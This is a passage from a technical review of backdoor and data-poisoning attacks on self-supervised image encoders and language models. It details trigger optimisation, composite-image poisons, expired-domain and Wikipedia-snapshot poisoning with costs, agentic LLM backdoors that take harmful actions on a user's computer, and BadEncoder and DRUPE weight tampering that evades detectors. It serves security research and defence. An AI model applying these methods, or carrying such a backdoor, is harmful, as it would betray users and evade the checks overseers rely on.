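Here g_ψ is a small network that adds the trigger to an image x, x_r is a picture of the target class, t_1 and t_2 are random alterations, and f_θ is a practice encoder that stands in for the provider's. The attacker trains the practice encoder for a few steps on data poisoned with the current trigger, then adjusts the trigger so that triggered images land closer to the target class. The attacker repeats this process, sometimes restarting the practice encoder from scratch. The trigger may change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

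At a poisoning rate of 1%, this attack succeeded on 96% to almost 100% of ImageNet-100 images, including when the provider used a different pre-training method from the one in the attacker's practice run. But Chen and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the optimised trigger also sent 81% to 90% of images to the target class in encoders trained on clean data, which suggests that it worked mostly as an adversarial example there. On ImageNet-100 the clean rate was lower, between 9% and 31%. Sun and colleagues list chance-level rates for clean encoders, about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100, so the two groups' results differ on how much of the effect comes from the poisoning.

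### Composite images

The other group of attacks uses cropping directly. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) joins a photograph that the attacker wants the model to misread to a picture of the target class, either side by side or one above the other. Two random crops of the combined image often fall on different halves, and training then makes the encoder represent the two pictures more similarly. In an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the average similarity between the chosen photograph and pictures of the target class rose from 0.18 to 0.69.

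PoisonedEncoder, the attack whose CIFAR-10 results Gong reported, is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor because it has no trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, it also succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials on encoders trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, and in seven of ten trials on the full ImageNet. Using all four arrangements of the two pictures worked better than using only one, probably because the poisoned images were more varied.

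Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, turned the idea into a backdoor called CorruptEncoder. They cut an object of the target class out of its photograph, pasted it onto an unrelated background, and put the trigger elsewhere in the picture. Cutting out the object matters because the attacker has only a few photographs of it, and the encoder might otherwise tie the trigger to their backgrounds. The layout should make it as likely as possible that one crop shows only the object and the other only the trigger. For square crops of side s, that chance is

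$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where p_1 is the chance that a crop lies inside the object, p_2 is the chance that a crop contains the whole trigger and none of the object, and S is the largest possible crop. The best layout has the object in a corner, a background as high as the object and about twice as wide, and the trigger in the middle of the empty part.

If a picture has an object 100 pixels square and a 40-pixel trigger on a 200 × 100 background, a random 60-pixel crop has a 0.29 probability of lying inside the object and a 0.07 probability of containing the trigger without the object. With two crops, one lies inside the object and the other isolates the trigger about 4% of the time, so 200 passes through 650 such pictures would produce this pair more than 5,000 times. On a background 300 pixels wide, the chance of getting the pair drops to about 1.4%.

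Zhang and colleagues needed only three pictures of the target class for their attack, CorruptEncoder. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, it succeeded on 96% of test images from the 100 ImageNet classes used in pre-training, 72% in a task on pet breeds and 89% in one on flowers. When they adapted PoisonedEncoder to use a trigger, it reached 77% on the ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues got about 1% when they tested PoisonedEncoder on ImageNet-100, probably because they adapted it differently.

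Chen and colleagues noticed that the attack can still fail when a test image also shows something else, such as a panda, because the panda's features may outweigh the trigger. Their attack, noisy alignment, therefore replaces the plain background with a second photograph. One half of the poisoned picture is a photograph of the target class, such as a dog, and the other half is an unrelated photograph, such as a panda, with the trigger in its centre. When the two crops fall on different halves, the encoder has to match the triggered panda with the dog, which it can do only by ignoring the panda.

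The geometry shows why. Let u be the embedding of the target picture, with length 1, and v that of the triggered one. Split v into a part of length a along u and a remainder v_⊥ at right angles to it. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

With a = 0.6 and a remainder of length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder while a stays the same raises the similarity to 0.83. Training therefore shrinks the remainder, which holds the panda's features.

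At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, noisy alignment succeeded on 65% to 97% of ImageNet-100 images. PatchSearch, a filter designed to find such poisons, caught just under half of the poisoned images. The attack needs more material than CorruptEncoder, because Chen and colleagues used about 650 target-class photographs, as many as there were poisoned pictures. When they made every crop cover at least 80% of the picture, success fell from 82% to 0.5%, but the model also became much less accurate. So with composite pictures, the model does seem to learn the backdoor from separate crops.

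### How the attacks compare

The table compares the success rate originally reported for each backdoor on ImageNet-100, or a similar 100-class subset, with the results Chen and colleagues got when they ran every backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Success rates are in percent.

| Attack | Poisoning rate in its own paper | Success in its own paper | Rerun, MoCo v2 | Rerun, BYOL | Rerun, SimSiam | Rerun, SimCLR |
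|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on target class (Saha) | 0.5% | 9 (MoCo v2), 29 (BYOL) | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| CTRL | up to 1% | 20–39 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bi-level trigger optimisation | 1% | 96–100 | 45.1 | 77.6 | 31.6 | 51.0 |
| CorruptEncoder | 0.5% | 96 (MoCo v2) | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| Noisy alignment | 0.5% | 65–97 | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |

SimSiam is a simpler version of BYOL without the slowly updated copy of the network. The rerun of CorruptEncoder used an improved version of the attack with extra pictures of the target class.

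I'd be careful with the ranking.

Researchers report that each new attack beats the earlier ones, often by a wide margin, but results for the same attack can vary widely between tests. The plain patch scored 5.5% in the tests of Zhang and colleagues, 6% to 14% in those of Sun and colleagues, and 34% to 70% in the rerun. Target classes, image sizes and the amount of labelled data all differ between the papers. Training time also matters. Chen and colleagues measured success after 300 training passes, whereas CorruptEncoder often reached 60% to 80% in the first 50 to 100 passes and then declined.

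Training without labels does not by itself protect a model from backdoors. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised classifier on the plain-patch poisons, with correct labels, the attack succeeded 25% of the time on ImageNet-100, less often than with any of the four self-supervised methods.

An outsider also has to guess what users will do with the encoder. Noisy alignment was less effective when the downstream images looked unlike the pre-training images. With an encoder trained on ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 43% to 50% of the time on CIFAR-10.

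### Masked-image models

A masked autoencoder does not match pairs of views, so neither route applies directly. It could still learn to associate a trigger with a class if the trigger helps the decoder fill in the hidden patches. For example, a square that appears only on images of dogs is a clue that the hidden patches show a dog.

The plain patch attack had little effect on MAE. Saha and colleagues found that it raised the average number of false positives from 13 to 82, which is under 2% of the test images. They fine-tuned the whole MAE model, as its users normally would, but used a frozen encoder for the other methods. The weak result could therefore come from MAE's training objective or from the fine-tuning.

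In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) pre-trained MAE on 20 ImageNet classes and trained only a classification layer for each downstream task. A single copy of the trigger again had little effect. They suspected that the masking was hiding it, so they put nine copies on each poisoned picture. If each copy filled exactly one image patch, at least one would stay visible 92% of the time, compared with 25% for a single copy.

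Success rose to 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on STL-10, another ten-class benchmark. A clean encoder already sent 57% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target class, so the attack explains only part of that result. On STL-10 the clean rate was 17.5%, so the attack explains most of the success there. But the attack poisoned 4.5% of the data, which in a set of 20 classes is nearly every picture of the target class.

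It was also erratic, as nine white squares gave a lower success rate than no attack, and one coloured trigger succeeded 63% of the time on STL-10 but never on CIFAR-10. With CAE, a related model that also learns by predicting hidden patches, nine copies raised success on STL-10 only from 12.5% to 15.7%. Models can acquire a backdoor through masked-image pre-training, but these experiments suggest that it is considerably harder to poison than pre-training that matches views.

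### DINO and DINOv2

These image attacks were tested on methods such as SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL, but not on DINO or DINOv2. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes training DINO on poisoned data, but the data are speech recordings, and the resulting embeddings are used to defend a speech classifier. It is still unknown whether an outsider could backdoor DINOv2 with poisoned images.

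DINO can probably be backdoored. Its training closely resembles BYOL's, and Saha and colleagues found BYOL more vulnerable than MoCo v2, so training without wrong candidates evidently doesn't protect a model. Zhang and colleagues also tested SwAV, an earlier method that, like DINO, matches views through a set of learned categories, and they report that CorruptEncoder works across pre-training methods.

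The main reason to doubt that poisoning would work on DINOv2 is the size of its dataset. A poisoning rate of 0.5% would mean about 710,000 of its 142 million images. For CLIP, a few hundred poisoned pairs had much the same effect in small and large datasets, but the little evidence on image-only training suggests that poisoned images have less effect in a larger dataset. With MoCo v2 and the Rottweiler target, 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100 gave a success rate of 9%, while 1,300 in the full ImageNet, at a fifth of the poisoning rate, gave 2%. This is only one target in one experiment, and some of the triggered images were classified as similar breeds, of which the full ImageNet has many. DINOv2 also has a second loss for hidden patches, and its training images went through a selection step that might drop odd-looking composites. Altering the weights of a finished DINOv2 model would not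 show whether poisoned images can create a backdoor during training, because an attacker who can alter the weights doesn't need the training procedure.

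## Can an attacker get poisoned data into a real pre-training set?

In the experiments described so far, researchers added the poisoned examples to the training set themselves. A real attacker outside the provider has to get the provider to download them. Posting pictures online for a crawler to find might work, but the attacker can't tell how many will end up in a particular dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two routes that are more dependable. One exploits lists of web addresses whose contents change, and the other scheduled copies of websites that anyone can edit.

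### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, an open dataset for training models like CLIP, has about 400 million addresses with a caption for each. Storing the pictures would cost a lot, and sharing them raises copyright and privacy problems, so people who train on the dataset download each picture from its original website. The picture at an address can change at any time after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning", because the people who compiled the list and the people who later download from it see different pictures.

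When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, the name goes back on sale, and an attacker can buy it and choose what appears at all the old addresses without having to break into the website. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then kept the expired domains that a registrar was offering for sale and ranked them by images per dollar.

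They estimate that an attacker with $1,000 could control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A table in the same paper lists somewhat lower figures, dated 2023. The table below uses these and converts them into numbers of images in the last column.

| Dataset | Images listed (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000, at least | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
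| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
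| PubFig | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

For $60 a year, an attacker can control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, which is 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each. Spending $1,000 buys only about five times as many, because the attacker buys the cheapest images first.

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could already control 0.1% of it by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains. Its makers had spent nearly a year compiling the list, and some of the first domains had expired before the release.

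Buying a domain affects only people who download its pictures afterwards. To see whether people still do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, served no pictures, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains, and those pictures made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

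The method needs a public list of addresses, so it offers no such guarantee against a provider that keeps its list private. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) warns that poisoned data could also enter through the unofficial copies people share when access to a dataset is restricted. Someone who publishes a copy of an image-text dataset could change the captions as well as the pictures.

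### Controlling the images but not the captions

Someone who buys a domain can replace its images but can't change their captions, which are fixed in the published list. In the CLIP backdoor experiments, the attacker chose the caption for each poisoned image. With a target class of "basketball", an attacker who spends $60 on domains can use only those of the 40,000 images whose captions already mention basketball. If one caption in 1,000 did, the attacker would have about 40 suitable pairs, well short of the 300 or so in the 2021 experiments. If one in 100 did, there would be 400. The attacker can get more suitable pairs by choosing domains for their captions instead of their price, or by picking a target that many captions mention.

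Where suitable captions exist, the poisoned pairs are much like those of Carlini and Terzis.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning works under this restriction by training a ViT-B/32 CLIP on their own poisoned copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten ImageNet classes and, for each, found 1,000 images on buyable domains with captions that contained the class name. The domains for all ten classes cost less than $1,000 in total. For each class, they replaced all 1,000 images with copies of one unrelated photograph. The trained model's zero-shot classifier then assigned six of the ten photographs to the class whose images they had replaced.

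The same model also contained poisons aimed at the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. This filter uses CLIP embeddings to recognise sexual and other unsafe images. The attack paired each harmless photograph with 1,000 captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, and it worked for nine of ten photographs.

Both tests used targeted poisoning rather than backdoors. They show that an attacker can poison a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs without writing any captions, using 0.00025% of the data for each targeted photograph. A backdoor would need a trigger on many different photographs, and Carlini and colleagues did not test a backdoor at this scale.

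Encoders that learn from images alone don't use captions, so this restriction doesn't affect attacks on them. However, most of the successful attacks on image-only training poisoned at least 0.5% of the data, which would be about 2 million images in a dataset the size of LAION-400M. An attacker who spent $1,000 on expired domains would control only a tenth of that number, and reaching 2 million would take most of the 2.9 million images on all expired domains.

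### Editing pages just before a snapshot

The second route, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, suits an attacker who can change a page only briefly. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Developers, however, train on complete snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produces on a fixed schedule (the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition). A bad edit that is on the page when it is copied stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site.

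Making a snapshot of English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, and the program copies articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with 18 months of editing history and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

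Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. Their estimate ignores blocked accounts and limits on how fast one person can edit, so a real attacker would probably poison less. This route matters more for language models than for image encoders because the snapshots supply text, although some image datasets list pictures from Wikipedia articles.

### Hashes and delayed snapshots

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel of an image normally gives a completely different hash. Carlini and colleagues suggested that dataset maintainers publish a hash next to each image's address. The download program can then hash each image it receives and discard any that don't match. This stops the expired-domain attack if the maintainer calculated the hash before the attacker took over the domain, but an image that was already poisoned when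 the list was made would still pass.

However, websites often resize pictures, crop them, or save them in a new format for innocent reasons, and a cryptographic hash can't be used to distinguish these changes from an attack. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. Enforcing the hashes would therefore remove two thirds of the dataset.

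COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to a picture because they depend on how it looks. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who added cryptographic hashes of the images to six of the ten datasets: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION sets. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Users have to turn the check on, and many have a reason not to, because discarding images that fail it shrinks the dataset, which usually makes the model less accurate. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three more datasets came out after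 the first version of the paper, all without hashes.

For Wikipedia, one proposal is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't tell when to make an edit. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the copying took 24 hours, a bad edit made at a random time would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting in. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors would catch 90% of vandalism with a one-day delay, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks reasonable to a human reader.

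Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one in Conceptual Captions, owned by a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022. They checked a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious. This is weak reassurance, because they checked a small sample, and their search could not reveal later attacks or pictures that were poisoned from the start.

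### How DINOv2 and DINOv3 select their images

Getting an image into a web crawl doesn't guarantee that a model will train on it. Meta kept only a small part of the images it collected for DINOv2 and DINOv3, mainly because selected data gives better models. In shorter test runs of DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues got 84.8% on ImageNet with a linear probe after training on unselected images, and 87.2% after training on their final mix.

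For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues downloaded pictures linked from a public archive of web pages. After removing unsafe content and exact or near copies, they used an existing encoder to turn each picture into an embedding, and did the same for trusted "seed" datasets, including ImageNet and a collection of landmark photographs. For each image in a large seed dataset, they typically took the four most similar pictures from the web. For small seed datasets, they grouped the web pictures into clusters and sampled from the cluster that matched each seed image. This reduced 1.2 billion web images to a training set of 142 million.

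DINOv3 started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which the platform had already moderated. Siméoni and colleagues used DINOv2 embeddings to group the images into clusters at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones. They then sampled 1.69 billion images evenly across the clusters, so that common subjects didn't crowd out rare ones. A second part of the training set came from a search like DINOv2's, and a third consisted of public research datasets.

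Neither group tested this selection against poisoned images, so the effects described here are inferred. Removing near copies should stop an attack that repeats one picture many times, as the LAION-400M test did. It would have less effect on a backdoor attack, which normally uses many different photographs. The similarity search would drop most pictures unlike anything in the seed datasets, and the odd-looking composites in some image-only attacks might be among them. But a photograph of a Rottweiler with a small square on it still closely resembles other photographs of Rottweilers. The seed datasets are mostly well known, so an attacker can supply pictures of the right subjects, although there are a billion other pictures to select from.

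Selection could even raise the poisoning rate. Suppose 10,000 of the 1.2 billion pictures in the pool, or 0.0008%, are poisoned. If they pass at the average rate, about 1,200 remain and their share is unchanged. But if they all pass because they resemble the seed images, they make up 0.007% of the final 142 million. Sampling across clusters could also raise the rate, because if unusual poisoned pictures formed a small cluster of their own, the sampling would keep a larger share of them than of ordinary pictures.

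*TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for poisoned image-text data, makes the general point that checking an image's quality is different from checking it for malicious influence on training.

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) does address poisoning in selection systems like DINOv2's. Gupta and Passerone tested detectors on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, half of them altered. Their best detector, trained on as few as 100 of the pictures, classified all the rest correctly. However, the alterations were adversarial noise designed to fool a classifier, not backdoor triggers, and the pictures were not run through a selection system. The result therefore doesn't show whether backdoor poisons would get through one.

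Other developers now use DINOv2 to select data. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used a released DINOv2 model to pick training images for its encoder, LingBot-Vision, from about 2 billion images on the web. If the selecting model had a backdoor that linked a square to dogs, it could treat any picture containing the square as similar to the dog photographs and select it. Some developers also select their data less carefully. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained DINO models on less selected web data, and the best of these matched DINOv2's 86.5% on ImageNet, though with a much larger network.

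### A fixed share or a fixed number?

How much this matters depends on whether the number of poisoned examples an attack needs grows with the dataset. If an attack needs to poison 0.5% of the data, an attacker would need more than 8 million images to poison DINOv3's dataset of 1.69 billion. If it needs a few hundred poisoned examples regardless of the dataset's size, a larger dataset gives no protection and offers more places to put them.

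In the largest test of this, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

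Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra clean data. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained their two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and the attack worked about equally well. They did not test any number of poisoned examples between 100 and 250, so the minimum needed could still have varied somewhat between models.

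In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not test whether any of these pre-training backdoors would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this, with a backdoor that made the model take a harmful action on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, and the backdoor survived further training on clean data. They counted the backdoor as working on a test prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. By that measure, in the largest model, it worked on most prompts with one kind of trigger and on far fewer with another. Some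 effect remained at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 in the earlier study, which suggests that a small, fixed amount of poisoned data can plant a complex behaviour, but not reliably.

Poisoned text doesn't have to contain the behaviour it teaches. In *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret answers to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training data. They used optimisation to find other text that would have this effect, and needed less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They present the method as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone has trained on their data, but an attacker could use it to get past a filter that searches for the trigger or the unwanted answer.

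For CLIP, the evidence is mixed on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset. In the 2021 experiments, dataset size made almost no difference with 300 poisoned pairs, but it did with 75. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes attacks that poison captions instead of images. At a constant poisoning rate, their success rate rose with dataset size and then levelled off, which would not happen if only the share mattered.

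The targeted attacks, by contrast, suggest that the poisoned share of the data matters too. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million worked 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million worked 20% of the time. In LAION-400M, 1,000 pairs worked for six photographs out of ten. If only the number mattered, 1,000 pairs should have done far better than three. The shares are much closer, at 0.0001%, 0.0001% and 0.00025%. But Carlini and colleagues trained only one model on LAION-400M and didn't try fewer than 1,000 pairs, so a smaller number might have done just as well.

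Image-only training has been tested the least. Zhang and colleagues report that the size of the pre-training dataset makes little difference to CorruptEncoder, but they describe the attack by its poisoning rate, and at a constant rate a larger dataset contains more poisoned images. The comparison of ImageNet-100 with the full ImageNet in the previous section suggested that poisoned images become less effective when there are more clean ones.

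The number of times training uses each picture may also matter. In the small experiments, a model might go through 650 poisoned pictures 200 times, which makes 130,000 uses. The main phase of DINOv3's training drew images about 4 billion times from a set of more than 1.7 billion, so it used most pictures only two or three times. To reach 130,000 uses, an attacker would need roughly 60,000 poisoned pictures. The real number could be lower, because 60,000 different pictures may teach the backdoor better than 650 repeated ones, or higher, because the clean images may weaken the backdoor.

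## How can a provider put a backdoor into a finished model?

A dishonest provider, or a third party who republishes someone else's encoder, can change the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. In 2021, Jia and colleagues introduced BadEncoder, the first attack to do this to a self-supervised image encoder. Most of the later attacks in this section build on its method.

The attacker needs a clean encoder, a trigger, a collection of unlabelled images, and at least one photograph of the target class. This photograph, called a reference image, can come from the web. The attacker does not need access to the user's data or classifier, but must guess a class that the user's task will include.

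### The three losses

BadEncoder trains a copy of the clean encoder a little further, with a loss made of three parts. For one trigger and one reference image, they are

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here f is the clean encoder, f′ is the copy being altered, D is the set of unlabelled images, r is the reference image, e is the trigger, and s is cosine similarity. Each part reaches its minimum of −1 when the two embeddings it compares always point in the same direction.

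L₀ creates the backdoor. It falls as the embeddings of images with the trigger move closer to the reference image's embedding, whatever else those images show. L₁ keeps the reference image's embedding where the clean encoder put it, and L₂ does the same for ordinary images without the trigger. The attacker minimises the sum L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, and Jia and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1. Because the copy starts out identical to the clean encoder, L₁ and L₂ start about as low as they can go, so training mostly has to lower L₀ without raising them.

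### How an honest classifier inherits the backdoor

Suppose an encoder turns each image into an embedding of two numbers. It places priority signs, which tell drivers they have right of way, near (1, 0) and stop signs near (0, 1). Adding a white square to the corner of a stop sign barely changes the clean encoder's embedding, which is about (0.10, 0.99).

The attacker uses a picture of a priority sign as the reference image and trains the altered copy. After training, the copy still maps clean priority signs to points near (1, 0) and clean stop signs to points near (0, 1), but it maps a stop sign with the white square to (0.98, 0.20). For this image, the similarity to the reference image rose from 0.10 to 0.98, and the sum of the three losses fell from −2.10 to −2.98, close to the minimum of −3.

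A user then downloads the altered encoder and trains a classifier on clean, correctly labelled photographs. The classifier learns that an image shows a priority sign if the first number is larger than the second. It labels clean signs of both kinds correctly. Although the user has made no mistake, it also labels the stop sign with the white square as a priority sign, because the first number, 0.98, is larger than the second, 0.20.

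In the same example, the attacker needs L₁ because training could otherwise lower L₀ by moving the reference image and the triggered images together to some other point, such as (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity would be perfect, but the classifier would label both as stop signs. Without L₂, training could give every image the same embedding, which would also minimise L₀ but make the encoder useless.

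Jia and colleagues tested this by removing one loss at a time. They used an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, with "truck" as the target class. With all three losses, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. Without L₀ the rate was 9.5%, about the same as with a clean encoder, and without L₁ it was 59%. Removing L₂ cut the classifier's clean accuracy from 76% to 50% and the attack's success rate to 9%. With the damaged encoder, the classifier no longer recognised the reference truck, so it didn't label triggered images with similar features "truck" either.

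### Tests on small encoders, Google's encoder and CLIP

Jia and colleagues achieved the success rate of nearly 99% on traffic signs mentioned earlier with an encoder they had pre-trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles but no road signs. The trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels, which covered about a tenth of each image. Across six combinations of pre-training data and downstream task, the attack succeeded between 95% and 99.7% of the time.

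They then attacked two released models, OpenAI's CLIP and a SimCLR encoder that Google had pre-trained on ImageNet. The table shows the results in percent. The "trained" rows use a small classifier trained on labelled embeddings, and the "zero-shot" rows use CLIP's text encoder.

| Encoder and classifier | Task | Clean accuracy before attack | Clean accuracy after attack | Triggered images labelled as target, before | Triggered images labelled as target, after |
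|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, trained | Traffic signs | 76.5 | 78.4 | 5.5 | 98.9 |
| Google, trained | STL-10 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 10.2 | 100.0 |
| Google, trained | House numbers | 72.6 | 73.8 | 32.3 | 99.9 |
| CLIP, trained | Traffic signs | 82.4 | 82.1 | 5.4 | 99.3 |
| CLIP, trained | STL-10 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 10.0 | 99.8 |
| CLIP, trained | House numbers | 70.6 | 70.3 | 20.8 | 100.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.8 | 29.8 | 2.0 | 99.8 |
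| CLIP, zero-shot | STL-10 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 10.1 | 100.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | House numbers | 11.7 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

Clean accuracy in the table fell by at most 1.8 points, and in two rows it rose by more than a point. A user without the clean encoder for comparison would have no reason to notice. The last row means little, because CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on house numbers was barely better than guessing among ten digits even before the attack.

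BadEncoder works on zero-shot classifiers even though it doesn't change the text encoder. The clean CLIP already embeds the reference image of a truck near the text "a photo of a truck". L₁ keeps that image's embedding there, and L₀ moves the embeddings of triggered images towards it.

The attack also takes little compute. Jia and colleagues didn't have CLIP's training data, so they used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and went through them 200 times. That is 10 million image uses, compared with 400 million image-text pairs in a single pass through CLIP's own training data. The attacker's unlabelled images don't have to resemble the pre-training data. With 10,000 photographs of food, the attack on an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 still succeeded on 93% of traffic signs, 85% of house numbers and 98% of STL-10 images.

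The main results assume that the user's classifier labels the reference image correctly. When Jia and colleagues tried three truck pictures from the web, one gave a success rate of 99.7%, but the other two gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the classifier didn't recognise them as trucks. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so an attacker who can't see the user's classifier is more likely to succeed with several reference images.

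One encoder can also hold several backdoors. Jia and colleagues planted three at once, each triggered by a different coloured square. The success rates were 93% on the traffic-sign task and 100% on both the house-number and STL-10 tasks.

None of the three losses depends on how the encoder was pre-trained, so an attacker could in principle apply them to DINOv2, even if its data selection protects against poisoned images.

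### Spreading out the triggered embeddings

L₀ pulls every triggered image towards the same few reference images, so their embeddings end up almost identical. In the two-dimensional example, stop signs, speed limits and priority signs with the white square would land at nearly the same point. This clustering can reveal the backdoor, because clean photographs of different things do not cluster so tightly. Tao, Wang and colleagues, in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, measured an average similarity of 0.96 between triggered images in encoders attacked with BadEncoder, compared with 0.33 between clean images.

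Their own attack, DRUPE, spreads the triggered embeddings across the region where real images of the target class lie. An attacker usually has only a few reference images, too few to show where that region ends. DRUPE therefore makes about 50 altered versions of each by cropping and recolouring, and uses the clean encoder's embeddings of these versions as a rough map of the target class. It then pulls each triggered image towards whichever version is already nearest:

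$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\; \max_{r \in R}\; s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

where R is the enlarged set of reference images. Two further terms in the loss push the triggered images away from each other and keep versions of different reference images apart.

Another loss term reduces the overall distance between the triggered and clean embeddings, measured by projecting both sets onto many random lines and comparing how the points are spread along each line. Training could make this distance small by squeezing all the clean embeddings together, which would damage the encoder. To prevent this, Tao and colleagues divide the distance by a measure of how spread out the clean embeddings are, so that squeezing them increases the loss.

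With DRUPE, the average similarity between triggered images fell to 0.39, close to the 0.31 between clean ones. Its average success rate was 97.7%, compared with 99.0% for BadEncoder in the same tests. DECREE, which scans encoders for a small trigger that makes embeddings cluster, detected all ten encoders attacked with BadEncoder and none of the ten attacked with DRUPE.

Hiding the cluster reduced performance more on CLIP. In zero-shot classification of STL-10 images, DRUPE succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 99.5% for BadEncoder, and its clean accuracy was about two points lower.

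### Triggers that are hard to see

DRUPE still uses a visible patch. Researchers had already designed subtler triggers for ordinary supervised classifiers, such as a slight warping of the image or a photographic filter. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* tested these triggers with BadEncoder's losses, and most of them failed. Warping succeeded 11% of the time on average over six combinations of datasets, and two photo filters succeeded 21% and 26% of the time. The colour ripple from the CTRL attack reached 98% in one combination but no more than 41% in the other five.

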